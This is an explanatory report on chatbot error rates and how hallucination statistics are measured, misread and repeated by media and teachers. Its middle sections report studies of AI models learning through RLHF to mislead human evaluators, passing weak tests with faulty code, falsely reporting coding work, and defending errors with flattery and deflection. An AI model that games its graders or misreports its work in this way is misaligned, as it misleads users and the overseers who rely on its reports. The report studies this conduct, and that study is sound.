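The percentages of right and wrong answers on PersonQA are almost certainly shares of all questions, and the remainder is the share that the model declined. The two percentages add up to 63% for o1, 92% for o3 and 84% for o4-mini. The report describes PersonQA as measuring accuracy "on attempted answers", which suggests that the percentages leave out abstentions, but in that case they would add up to 100% for each model.

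| Measure | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| Published hallucination rate (overall error rate) | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| Abstentions | 37% | 8% | 16% |
| Error rate when answering | 25% | 36% | 57% |
| Wrong-instead-of-abstaining rate | 30% | 80% | 75% |
| Net score | 31 | 26 | −12 |

*The last four rows follow from the first two.*

For every 100 questions, o3 attempted 29 more than o1, and gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, both accurate and inaccurate. That explains the larger number of errors, but o3 also got a larger share of its answers wrong, 36% compared with 25% for o1. One possible reason is that o1 declined the hardest questions and o3 attempted them. If o3 did exactly as well as o1 on the 63 questions that o1 attempted, it got 17 of the other 29 wrong, which is enough to account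 for the higher error rate. Another possibility is that o3 was less accurate on the same questions. The published totals fit both explanations, and OpenAI said it needed more research to understand the cause.

Whether o3 was worse than o1 depends on how much harm errors do. Because o3 gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones, it is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about 70% as much harm as a right answer does good. The paid search tools in the Tow Center's test involved a similar trade-off. The o4-mini result is weaker evidence about capability, because o4-mini was newer than o1 but also smaller, and smaller models store fewer facts.

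Extended reasoning alone doesn't explain o3's result. According to Techzine, GPT-4.5, which did not reason at length before answering, had a hallucination rate of 19% on PersonQA, while o1, which did, had a rate of 16%. The gap between o1 and o3 was also much smaller on SimpleQA, where o1 answered 44% of questions wrongly and o3 51%. Willison (2025) noted in his blog post *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* that OpenAI had published few details of PersonQA, and doubted that the result deserved dozens of headlines.

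### What later models showed

OpenAI's next reasoning model, GPT-5 thinking, reversed the increase. The closest test to PersonQA in the company's report on GPT-5 is FActScore, in which models write biographies of notable people. Without browsing, OpenAI found errors in 24.2% of o3's claims, compared with 5.6% for the older GPT-4o and 3.7% for GPT-5 thinking. So o3 was unusually unreliable about people on more than one test, but its successor was not. In a companion chart, OpenAI reported that the rates with browsing fell to 5.7% for o3 and 1.0% for GPT-5 thinking.

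The improvement on SimpleQA was much smaller. In a rerun with a later version of o3, GPT-5 thinking answered 40% of the questions wrongly and o3 46%. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 55% and 54%, so most of the improvement came from GPT-5 thinking declining to answer questions it might have got wrong.

More recent comparisons also mostly favour the newer model. Fortune reported that OpenAI had restored the original hallucination rates on its launch page for GPT-6 Astra. Those figures put Astra's rate at about a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's. But Claude Fable 5.1 repeated the o3 pattern on a smaller scale, giving slightly more right answers and slightly more wrong ones than Fable 5 on AA-Omniscience.

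A more capable model can make more errors than the one before it, especially if it declines fewer questions. But among models since 2025, better ones do not generally hallucinate more.

### Errors that few readers can check

As models improve, their remaining mistakes may be ones that an ordinary reader is unlikely to spot. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, 100 multiple-choice questions in English and Turkish. The models answered 97.7% correctly. In an earlier study, ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5 answered 68.2% of comparable questions correctly.

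Only 23 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, and 10 of those were on just two questions. One question asked for the probability that a woman carries the gene for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease that mainly affects boys. Her family history gives her a 1 in 2 chance of being a carrier, but she has three unaffected sons. If she is a carrier, each son had a 1 in 2 chance of escaping the disease, so the chance that all three would escape it is 1 in 8. If she isn't a carrier, we can treat their being unaffected as certain. The probability that she is a carrier is then:

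(1/2 × 1/8) / (1/2 × 1/8 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/9

A patient who received a different figure would probably have no reason to doubt it unless she could do this calculation.

The other question asked for the smallest human chromosome. The answer is chromosome 21, but every wrong answer was 22, which geneticists traditionally taught was the smallest. The question is short and looks easy, but a student who checked the wrong answer in an old textbook might find it confirmed.

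Asking a second chatbot may not reveal an error, because different models can give the same wrong answer. Gündoğdu Öğütlü and colleagues tested five models in two languages. Five questions drew more than one wrong answer, and on each of them all the wrong answers were the same. Some of this agreement could come from a single model making the same mistake in both languages. But the two hardest questions each drew five wrong answers, so at least three models must have made the same mistake on each. The researchers treat the finding as exploratory because it depends on so few questions.

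Older models often failed in more obvious ways. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, compared 32 models released between 2020 and 2023, from OpenAI's early GPT-3 models to GPT-4 and two families of open models. They classed responses as correct, incorrect or "avoidant". Avoidant responses included refusals and text that made no sense as an answer, which was common in the oldest models. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions gave more correct answers and far fewer avoidant ones, but plausible wrong answers replaced many of the avoidant responses. The share of non-correct responses that were wrong rather than avoidant, which is the wrong-instead-of-abstaining rate, rose sharply.

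People easily recognize nonsense, but other errors can be harder to notice. When Zhou and colleagues asked people, mostly non-experts, to judge whether models' answers were correct, the participants often accepted wrong answers, even to questions they recognized as difficult. They were reliable only on easy additions and on a wider range of anagrams. An anagram can be hard to solve but is easy to check, because the reader only has to compare the letters. By contrast, checking an answer about the largest city within 98 km of Altea, Spain, requires a map and population figures. How well people catch errors therefore depends on how easy the answer is to check, which can differ from how hard the question is.

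The study left out models that reason at length or use tools, so it doesn't describe today's chatbots. Zhou and colleagues later documented dozens of similar failures in newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These examples show that the failures persisted, but don't show how common the problems were.

### Training that rewards convincing answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model using people's judgements of its answers. If people sometimes approve an answer because it is persuasive, the training rewards persuasiveness as well as accuracy. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this would make wrong answers more convincing. They did not tell the models to mislead anyone.

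The researchers used two small open models. One read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice, while the other wrote computer programs. For the question-answering model, the researchers tried two sources of reward. One imitated people's ratings of similar arguments, and the other imitated the preferences of visitors to ChatbotArena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. They rewarded the programming model when its program passed two very simple tests, because the people who would judge the programs usually relied on a few simple tests of their own.

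The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes for each program. Neither group knew whether an output came from before or after the training. The table shows how often they accepted wrong outputs as correct:

| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
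| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, ChatbotArena preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models were hardly any more accurate after the training, but the share of their outputs that people approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. When the reward was based on ratings of similar arguments, readers misjudged 58.5% of all the answers, more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

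Before training, the question-answering model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and the evidence it invented was more believable. One reader accepted a wrong answer about open-access journals because of statistics the model had made up. The programs also became harder to read after training, so the students relied more on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. In one example, the program written after training passed only 27% of a full set of tests, compared with 58% for the one written before, but the earlier program's error was easier to find.

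The reward seems to be the cause. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often. The size of the effect may not carry over to commercial chatbots, which are much larger and trained in more varied ways. The readers were also artificially rushed, with three minutes for passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, more than most people can read in that time. But many chatbot users spend less than three minutes checking an answer.

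In its report on GPT-5, OpenAI acknowledged that reinforcement learning can teach models to be overconfident or to trick fallible graders. To test for this, the company asked models questions about pictures but removed the pictures. Its grader classed 87% of o3's responses as deceptive, compared with 9% for GPT-5 thinking, which OpenAI had rewarded during training for admitting when it could not do a task. In tests designed to provoke false reports about coding work, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented what it had done four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. Developers can evidently reduce this behaviour by changing what they reward. However, these tests measure how often models give misleading responses, not how many people believe them.

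### Challenging an answer in the same chat

A user who doubts an answer can ask the chatbot to justify it, but the reply may be a more persuasive argument for the same mistake. In *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, Walsh describes a study by researchers at Harvard, MIT and the University of Warwick. They logged 4,339 prompts from 72 Boston Consulting Group employees, who were using GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment.

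When the consultants questioned its recommendation, GPT-4 produced more statistics and other information to support it. When they pressed further, it apologized, flattered them and promised to be more thorough, but kept the same conclusion. If they still objected, it used a wider range of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to their working relationship. In one reply, it apologized for "the confusion" and suggested that the consultant had not provided any financial data.

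*LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives the number of consultants as 244. The smaller figure may cover only those who tried to check the model's answers. "Manipulating" is a strong word for what the logs can show. They record GPT-4's replies, but a model should defend an answer that is right. Neither account reports how often the disputed answers were wrong or how often the consultants gave in. GPT-4 is also several generations old.

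A chatbot that gives way too easily is no more helpful than one that resists correction, because a user who is told "you're right" learns no more about the facts than one who meets resistance. OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o in 2025 because it was sycophantic (it told users what they wanted to hear), and then trained GPT-5 to do this less. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, published in May 2026, describes the familiar case of a chatbot that admits a mistake and then makes another.

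The BCG researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat. They also suggest that companies use separate models as "judge agents" to criticize the first model's output. The genetics results are a reason to give such a judge access to sources, because the judge may have learned the same false fact.

### Why people check less when errors are rare

Checking becomes less rewarding as a model improves. Suppose checking an answer takes two minutes and always works. If 1 answer in 10 is wrong, the user finds an error every 20 minutes on average. If 1 in 100 is wrong, finding one takes 200 minutes. At that point, many people would reasonably stop checking answers about films or recipes, but they might also stop checking answers about medicines, which would be dangerous.

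Axios warns that people may stop checking altogether if models become accurate enough, but its evidence is indirect, since none of its examples shows that people checked less because a model had improved. It cites a book about AI and truth that contained several invented or misattributed quotations, and a reporter on AI who lost his job after publishing quotations that an AI tool had made up. These errors were not especially hard to check, since an author can look for the original or ask the person quoted. Axios also cites a March 2026 paper which found that service workers failed to check AI-generated content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. Poor management could cause that however accurate the model was.

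People can still check AI output well when they have something to compare it with. Axios also reports a study in which first-year medical students revised their own clinical notes using AI-written drafts. The drafts often left out important details, such as how long a patient had had a symptom, but the students generally maintained the quality of their notes. They could compare the drafts with their own notes, whereas a patient reading a chatbot's medical advice has no such notes to compare it with.

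### How many errors get past the user

The number of errors that users end up believing depends on both how many the model makes and how many the users catch:

uncaught errors = errors × (1 − share caught)

Suppose an older model makes 10 errors in 100 answers and the user catches 80% of them, which leaves 2. A newer model makes 4 errors, but they are harder to spot and the user has become less careful, so the user catches 25% of them, which leaves 3. The user now believes more false answers than before, even though the newer model is much more accurate.

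| Invented example | Errors in 100 answers | Share caught | Uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 10 | 80% | 2 |
| Newer model | 4 | 25% | 3 |
| Newer model, more careful user | 4 | 50% | 2 |
| Much better model, no checking | 1 | 0% | 1 |

This reversal has a limit, because a user can't miss more errors than the model makes. The user in the example missed 20% of the older model's errors, so any model that makes less than 20% as many errors will leave fewer uncaught, even if the user stops checking entirely.

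The same reasoning applies to OpenAI's tests on everyday conversations, in which 12.7% of o3's claims and 4.5% of GPT-5 thinking's were wrong. GPT-5 thinking made about 35% as many errors per claim. If users missed more than 35% of o3's errors, fewer errors got past them with GPT-5 thinking, even if they caught none of its errors. If they were very careful and missed only 20% of o3's errors, about 2.5 false claims in every 100 got past them, and GPT-5 thinking would do worse only if they missed more than 56% of its errors. OpenAI did not measure how many errors users caught, but it seems unlikely that most users caught two thirds of o3's.

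In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, training on imperfect rewards increased the share of wrong outputs that people accepted by a factor of 1.5 to 1.6. A model would have to make 33% to 38% fewer errors to offset an increase of that size. GPT-5 thinking made about 65% fewer errors than o3, but the comparison can only be rough because these models and their tasks differ so much from those in the experiment.

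Some improvements also make errors easier to avoid or catch. When a cautious model such as Gemini 4 Argon declines a question, the user can see that the answer is missing. Browsing reduced GPT-5 thinking's error rate on biographies from 3.7% to 1.0%, and links to sources let readers check claims, provided that the links support them. Automated checkers can look up more claims than a person has time for, but not every detection method works on new cases. Wen and colleagues tried one that examines a model's internal activity. It identified faulty programs almost perfectly when researchers had deliberately trained the model to write them, but did hardly better than chance on the programs in their own experiment.

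For people who rarely check, a model that makes fewer errors is almost always safer, because they weren't catching the old errors. The people most at risk from harder-to-notice errors are those who used to check carefully and now rely on the model's good record, or who use it for subjects they can't judge. An editor who caught nearly every invented quotation in 2024 could let more into print today if she stopped checking, even though the model produces fewer.

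## How an error statistic loses its context

How carefully people check a chatbot's answers depends partly on what they have heard about its errors. Most people hear a percentage from a headline or a colleague, without the study that produced it. By then the figure may be missing the task tested, the date of the test or the definition of an error, and people may mistake the result of one test for the error rate of AI in general.

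### From "citing news" to "about half the time"

The Tow Center asked AI search tools to identify news articles from excerpts, and the tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. CJR named the task in its summary line, "They're all bad at citing news." Fortune (2025) also named it, reporting that the tools were wrong more than 60% of the time "when citing news".

Other outlets changed the claim, as Gizmodo did in its headline *AI Search Engines Invent Sources for ~60% of Queries, Study Finds*. Some tools did invent web addresses, but a wrong answer could also name a real article that was the wrong one. CJR found fabricated or broken links in more than half of the responses from Gemini and Grok 3, and far less often in responses from the other six tools. Even if every response from Gemini and Grok 3 had contained an invented link, nearly half of the other tools' responses would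 have needed one to bring the total to 60%. Gizmodo also gave Grok's error rate as 97%, but the highest rate in the study was 94%.

GovTech's *How often do AI search engines cite incorrect sources?* answers the question in its title with "Sixty percent of the time." The text below it describes the test accurately, but anyone who reads only the question and answer will take the figure for a general rate. Digital Content Next's *AI search has a news citation problem* (2025) doesn't mention the task and applies the figure to "AI-generated responses". It also lists Claude, Meta AI and Google's AI Overviews among the tools in the study. The Tow Center tested none of them, so a reader deciding whether to trust Claude would be relying on results from other tools.

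In May 2026, a fact-checker at the technology magazine WIRED combined the Tow Center's 60% with the EBU's 45% and concluded that AI "could be wrong about half the time". But the Tow Center counted failures to identify an article, while the EBU counted answers about the news with any significant issue, including poor sourcing.

Averaging two results makes sense when they measure the same thing, as two polls of the same voters might. Here the average depends on which of the EBU's figures the writer picks. The EBU found significant accuracy problems in 20% of answers and issues of any size in 81%. A writer could average the other study's 60% with the first figure and report "about 40% of the time", or with the second and report "about 70% of the time", with equal justification.

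The WIRED article's most quotable phrase, "wrong about half the time," is easy to repeat without its context. The fact-checker also wrote that a single figure is hard to pin down and admitted that people make mistakes too. Both studies are more relevant to a fact-checker, who has to trace quotations and verify news, than to someone asking for a recipe.

Critics replied in July 2026 that the tests were old and that the article gave no human error rate. They were right about the tests' age. The Tow Center ran its test 15 months before the article appeared, and the EBU collected its answers about a year before, so neither could support a present-tense claim about AI. But we can't infer the current error rate from the age of a test, and newer results on news were not especially reassuring. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes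 Forum AI's study of more than 3,100 questions, in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained at least one factual error.

Forum AI's study also found that 90% of the election answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. At most 36% contained a factual error, so at least 54% failed without one. Shortening this to "chatbots get elections wrong 90% of the time" would repeat what happened to the 45% figure, on a larger scale.

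### GPT-5.5 and the 86%

Artificial Analysis gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a hallucination rate of 86% on AA-Omniscience. That rate leaves out correct answers, and GPT-5.5 got 57% of the questions right, so the 86% applies only to the other 43%:

0.86 × (1 − 0.57) = 0.37

GPT-5.5 was wrong on about 37% of all questions. It declined the remaining 6%, or got them only partly right.

| Possible reading of the 86% | What the test shows |
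|---|---|
| "It got 86% of the questions wrong" | It got about 37% wrong |
| "86% of the answers it gave were false" | Between 37% and 39% were false |
| "When it lacked the right answer, it usually gave a wrong one" | Correct |
| "86% of what it tells its users is false" | The test does not measure this |

The first two readings overstate the error rate by more than a factor of two. The last is even further off, because this is a closed-book test of difficult questions. The 86% is still good evidence that GPT-5.5 rarely declined to answer when it lacked the correct answer, which matters to anyone who relies on a chatbot to indicate when it can't answer a question.

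GPT-5.5 had a higher hallucination rate than GPT-5 (86% compared with 81%), but it gave about 18 more right answers and 12 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. A journalist could truthfully report either that OpenAI's hallucination rate had risen or that its model now gave a quarter fewer false answers, but only the second report would help a reader choose between the two models.

### Wrong on 57% of financial questions

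*AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (Professional Adviser, 2026) and *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reported the same study in September. The study came from Saturn, a British company that sells AI software to financial advice firms. Those firms benefit if the public concludes that a general chatbot can't replace an adviser, so Saturn has an interest in the result. That is a reason to look closely at how the chatbots' answers were marked, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

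Saturn asked 18 models 121 questions, five times each, on subjects such as debt, student loans, mortgages, pensions and inheritance tax. The 57% is an average over 17 of the models, because Saturn left out one that its developer had retired. An answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline, so an answer could fail even if everything in it was true.

Randall reports how often Saturn gave each of the main reasons for failure. Multiplying these shares by 57% gives a rough picture of all the answers:

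| Reason for failing | Share of failures | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Left out a required figure, limit or deadline | 18.4% | 10.5% |
| Incomplete in some other way | 37.1% | 21.1% |
| Made up a rule | 6.1% | 3.5% |
| Gave out-of-date regulatory guidance | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| Other reasons | 36.1% | 20.6% |

*The last row and the last column follow from the published figures, if each failure had one reason.*

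About 32% of all answers failed because they were incomplete, and about 25% failed for other reasons. Some of the incomplete answers may also have contained false statements, so the share with an error could be higher than 25%. Even 25% is a large share for questions about people's savings, but a reader of either headline would probably think that 57% of the answers contained something false.

Saturn's rule is strict, and it lowers the pass rate more when an answer must include more elements. Suppose a good answer needs eight elements, and a model has an independent 90% chance of including each one. The chance that it includes all eight is 0.9<sup>8</sup>, or 43%, which happens to be the average pass rate in Saturn's test. A marker who gave credit for each element would score the same answers at 90% on average.

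Which?, a British consumer organization, gave partial credit when it tested chatbots on money questions. Its researchers scored each answer out of 100, with up to 20 points for each of five qualities, including accuracy and clarity. They found the chatbots generally good at searching the web and summarizing the results, and best on simple questions, such as how much the state pension is worth. The two tests used different questions and models, so their results aren't directly comparable, but the marking alone could explain much of the difference in tone.

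Which way of marking is better depends on how the answer will be used. Saturn's rule makes sense for someone about to move a pension, because a missing tax limit can cost them as much as a false one. An answer with seven of the eight elements may be enough for someone who wants to know roughly how a pension works before seeing an adviser.

The average also combines very different failure rates across models and questions. Free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%. Claude Opus 5, the best model, failed 39% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5, the worst free model, failed 82%. On the hardest questions, which combined several tax rules and exact figures, the average failure rate was 88%, and Professional Adviser reports that some models failed 99% of them. On the easiest questions, which needed no calculation, 46% of answers failed, probably in part because of strict marking.

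Saturn introduced some of the confusion itself. In its summary of *Artificial Authority* (2026), the company states that the models "made mistakes 57% of the time", without mentioning omissions. Randall's news article describes the statistic more fully, using the phrase "incorrect or incomplete" in its opening sentence.

### Wrong on 86% of shopping questions

Later the same month, Cawley (2026) reported in *Study*, an article for the website Tech.co, that AI shopping assistants "Are Wrong 86% of the Time". The research came from Product.ai, a startup that checks product claims against evidence and so stands to gain from showing that chatbots' claims need checking. According to The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026), the company asked the free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity 220 questions about products such as laptops,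 mattresses and sunscreen. It asked each version every question five times and collected 8,794 responses.

The 86% is the share of questions that produced a "repeatable factual conflict", such as a contradictory price, an old product presented as current, or a specification on which the chatbots disagreed. Each question had up to 40 responses. If seven of the eight versions gave the right screen size for a television and one kept giving a different size, the question could count toward the 86% even though most of the responses were right.

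If each version got a detail wrong on 22% of the questions, independently of the others, all eight would be right on about 14% of the questions (0.78<sup>8</sup>) and at least one would be wrong on the other 86%. An error rate of 22% for each version could therefore produce Product.ai's headline figure. The real versions don't err independently, so this is an illustration, not an estimate of their error rate.

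Conflicts are also an imperfect sign of errors. Two chatbots can quote different prices from different shops and both be right. If every chatbot repeats the same false specification, their answers will not conflict. Questions comparing two products produced conflicts 97% of the time, against 75% for simple factual questions, probably in part because a comparison contains more details on which to disagree.

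Product.ai was able to check 913 answers about prices against the current listing, and 85% matched. That result would surprise anyone who saw only the headline.

The remaining 15%, or about 137 answers, were off by a median of $300. Cawley quotes the researchers' sentence, which begins "When a price was wrong", but drops that condition in his own summary and writes that AI was off by a median of $300 on expensive items. The median error over all 913 prices was zero, because more than half were exactly right. A chatbot that is usually right and occasionally far off is still useful to a shopper who checks the price before paying, but one that was usually off by a few hundred dollars would be useless for prices.

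The News International also reports how often each version made a "costly error", which is probably the most useful figure for choosing between them. The rates ranged from 14% for paid Perplexity to 56% for free Gemini, with paid ChatGPT at 17%. Claude's rate dropped from 44% in the free version to 21% in the paid one, while Gemini's dropped only from 56% to 54%.

### Reassuring figures

Figures that make chatbots look good lose their context in the same way. One example is the claim that chatbots hallucinate only "1 to 2 percent" of the time. Tests have produced such numbers. On Vectara's original test, 1.4% of GPT-5's summaries of short documents contained unsupported material, and Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences in machine-written clinical notes.

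Neither result is a general error rate. GPT-5's rate rose above 10% on Vectara's harder documents. The clinical figure is a rate per sentence, and if errors were independent, a 20-sentence note would have about a 26% chance of containing at least one. A hospital manager who took "1.47%" to mean one faulty note in 70 might be far too optimistic.

Relative reductions need a different kind of context. One AI company announced that a new model made "52.5% fewer" errors, but gave no starting rate. Without it, a reader can't tell how many errors remain or how many the change prevents:

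| Error rate of the old model | Error rate of the new model | Errors avoided in 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 19% | 21 |
| 10% | 4.75% | about 5 |
| 1% | 0.475% | about 0.5 |

*Invented starting rates, each reduced by 52.5%.*

The new model is still unreliable in the first row, while in the last row the old model was already so accurate that most users would never notice the improvement. A relative reduction can still be useful to someone who already knows the starting rate. For example, a law firm that has measured its current chatbot's error rate could apply the 52.5% reduction to that figure, if its work resembles the company's test.

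The size of a relative reduction also depends heavily on the test. OpenAI's published results for o3 and its successor GPT-5 thinking allow at least four:

| What OpenAI measured | o3 | GPT-5 thinking | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers on SimpleQA | 46% | 40% | 13% |
| Wrong claims in everyday conversations | 12.7% | 4.5% | 65% |
| Everyday responses with a major error | 22.0% | 4.8% | 78% |
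| Wrong claims in biographies, without browsing | 24.2% | 3.7% | 85% |

*The last column follows from the other two.*

A company could choose any of these for an announcement without saying anything false. Critics can choose too, since they can accurately describe a rise from 1% to 2% as a doubling or as a change of one answer in 100.

The decimal point in "52.5%" suggests more precision than a test may have. Suppose an old model made 40 errors on a test and a new one made 19. The reduction is exactly 52.5%, but with so few errors, chance could easily account for much of it, and the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 72%. With thousands of errors, the range would be narrow. Readers need the error counts, or at least the number of questions, to judge how precise the figure is.

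### When a human baseline matters

The critics of the WIRED article also wanted to know how often people are wrong. A human baseline is the error rate of people who do the same task under the same conditions. Without one, no one can show that chatbots are less reliable than people.

A baseline can change the meaning of a figure completely. Gavi's *AI shows promise in the fight against fake news* mentions a preliminary study in which an early 2025 version of Grok agreed with human fact-checkers about 55% of the time when users asked it to verify claims. On its own, that sounds dismal. But the fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64% of the time. Grok was about 9 points short of the human level, and much of its disagreement with the fact-checkers probably came from the difficulty of the claims. (Agreement is not the same as accuracy, and two fact-checkers can agree and both be wrong.)

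To compare financial advisers with the chatbots in Saturn's test under the same conditions, someone would have to give the advisers the same 121 questions in writing, allow them a realistic amount of time and fail any answer with an omission. Many good advisers would probably fail some questions, because they couldn't ask about the client's circumstances or send a missing figure the next day, as they can in practice. Comparing the chatbots' 57% with the rate of complaints against advisers would be meaningless, because clients don't complain about every omitted deadline.

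Some human baselines can be measured but aren't very useful. Almost anyone would do badly on AA-Omniscience, for example, and a model that beats people on it has shown that it stores more facts than they do. A lawyer's clients care more about how often she is wrong after looking up the case than about how many cases she remembers, and the test doesn't measure that error rate for people or for models.

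Many decisions don't require a human baseline. If 15% of a chatbot's prices are wrong, a shopper should check the price before buying, whether shop assistants get 5% wrong or 25%. Someone choosing between two chatbots needs to compare their error rates. For many questions, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is a search engine, so AISI's comparison of chatbots with internet search is more useful than a comparison with people working from memory.

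Equal error rates don't imply equal harm. An adviser who misunderstands a pension rule misleads her own clients, while a popular chatbot can give the same false answer to everyone who asks. "People make mistakes too" is a good reply to the claim that AI is uniquely unreliable, but a poor one to someone who has found that a chatbot makes up tax rules.

### Rewriting a bare statistic

Take the claim "AI gets financial questions wrong 57% of the time." The published details of Saturn's study support a longer version:

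*In a test published in September 2026 by Saturn, which sells AI to financial advisers, 17 AI models gave wrong or incomplete answers to 121 questions about money 57% of the time on average, and more than half of the failures were incomplete answers.*

| Added words | What they contribute |
|---|---|
| "In a test published in September 2026" | The figure comes from one test, and a reader in 2028 will know to look for a newer one. |
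| "by Saturn, which sells AI to financial advisers" | Readers can find the study and take the company's interests into account. |
| "17 AI models ... on average" | The 57% describes no particular chatbot. The best model failed 39% of the time. |
| "wrong or incomplete" | An answer could fail without containing anything false. |
| "121 questions about money" | The figure does not cover history homework or recipes, and a different mix of easy and hard questions would have changed it. |
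| "more than half of the failures were incomplete answers" | Readers can judge how far the 57% overstates the share of answers that were actually false. |

The sentence has more than 40 words, far too long for a headline. An editor could cut the number of models and questions first, since they can go in the article. The words "or incomplete" should be cut last, because they are short and prevent the most serious misunderstanding.

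## How teachers and students use claims about AI errors

Many pupils already use chatbots for schoolwork, so teachers have a practical reason to warn them about errors. TechRound, a British news site, describes an Oxford University Press survey in which 80% of pupils aged 13 to 18 used AI for schoolwork, but only 47% felt confident about spotting AI-generated misinformation. Some teachers talk about errors to deter copying. Others want to teach pupils to check AI's answers or to justify keeping AI out of lessons, and a claim that suits one purpose may be useless for another.

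### Copying, checking and bans

Jody Rowan, an English teacher who opposes generative AI in schools, uses AI's errors partly to catch students who copy from it. She told The Thunderbeat, a school newspaper, that when writing doesn't sound like the student who handed it in, one of the first things she does is check the sources, because AI makes up citations. She and her colleagues have also cut back on iPads and moved towards pencil and paper.

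An invented reference is good evidence that a student never read the source. A genuine reference is much weaker evidence that they did, since a chatbot with web search can supply those too. Rowan mainly objects that students use AI "instead of learning". This objection doesn't depend on AI making errors, because a student who copies an essay learns just as little when the essay is perfect. For a teacher who wants a ban, this is a better argument than an error rate that changes with every new model.

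Nate Bowling used ChatGPT's errors to teach his students to check what AI tells them. His essay *Oooh, These AIs Be Lying* (2025) describes a small group of students who did their work with AI and then struggled in written assessments in class. The AI had also often given them wrong information. He therefore set aside 15 minutes of a lesson and asked ChatGPT for examples of things the US government spends $40 billion a year on. His students checked the figures against government websites and news sources and found that nearly all of them were wrong. For example, the Department of Homeland Security's 2024 budget was $103 billion, more than twice ChatGPT's figure.

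Each student then asked ChatGPT about a subject they knew well. It misidentified the guitarist and bassist of one student's favourite band, invented titles by another's favourite author, and made mistakes about a neighbourhood in Beirut and the history of an Egyptian football team.

Bowling's essay includes a chart of published hallucination rates, and in the caption he tells anyone who believes them, "I wanna sell you a bridge". His lesson doesn't refute the figures, though his doubts are understandable. He had seen hallucinations "dozens of times", but he doesn't say out of how many answers, and his students were looking for mistakes. Questions about a band's bassist also resemble those in hard closed-book tests, which models often answered incorrectly. The $40 billion question may itself have caused some errors, because a model without enough true examples could complete the list only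 by changing the figures.

### Guidance that relies on old or incomplete evidence

Augusta University's *How to Identify AI Misinformation in Education* mentions events from 2025 but also relies on two older examples. In one, from 2022, ChatGPT cited a non-existent medical study claiming that a COVID-19 vaccine had worked for only 2 people in 100. In the other, from 2023, NewsGuard gave ChatGPT 100 false narratives, and ChatGPT wrote detailed fake articles and essays supporting 80 of them.

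Besides being old, the first two examples show a chatbot writing misinformation on request. By Augusta's account, the user in the first had asked ChatGPT to report fake studies, and in the second NewsGuard supplied the falsehoods. A student with an honest question about the French Revolution needs to know how often the answer will be wrong. The same guidance includes a more recent and more relevant example from 2025, when two American newspapers published a summer reading list, drafted with AI, that recommended several books that did not exist.

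Duke University's *AI Accuracy and Limitations* tells teachers that leading chatbots "incorrectly cite their sources 60% of the time". This appears to be the Tow Center's result, but Duke doesn't mention the task or the date. TechRound similarly reports that OpenAI's o3 "hallucinated 33% of the time", without mentioning that the questions were all about people.

Teachers who repeat claims such as "AI is wrong 60% of the time" risk losing their students' trust. A student who hears this and then gets ten correct answers about photosynthesis may start to ignore the teacher's other warnings, including valid ones.

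### Why learners are at a disadvantage

Dan Williams, an assistant headteacher quoted by TechRound, says of pupils who copy from AI, "They don't yet have the knowledge to test whether something is correct." To catch an error, a student often needs to know the very thing they are using the chatbot to learn.

In *VArsity* (2025), 30 power-engineering students looked for errors in a solution by ChatGPT o1 that contained three. Eleven students found all three errors, five found two, seven found one and seven found none. Together they found 50 of a possible 90 (56%). One student solved the problem before looking at ChatGPT's solution, got the same wrong answer, and then didn't know how to proceed.

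Comparisons between novices and experts also support Williams. In an experiment in Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, AI explanations improved laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave a convincing rationale for bad advice. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) found that undergraduates who knew more about programming were better at accepting helpful suggestions and rejecting misleading ones.

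Expertise doesn't fully protect people from being misled by AI errors. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared trained tutors with paid participants from the website Prolific on decisions about tutoring. When the AI suggested a wrong label without an explanation, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the Prolific participants 75.5% of the time.

A wrong answer can also make a student give up on a task. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025) used an exercise designed to make GPT-3.5 fail. After several failed attempts to fix faulty code, the chatbot told one student that the code had no errors. The student then closed the session, perhaps believing the exercise was at fault.

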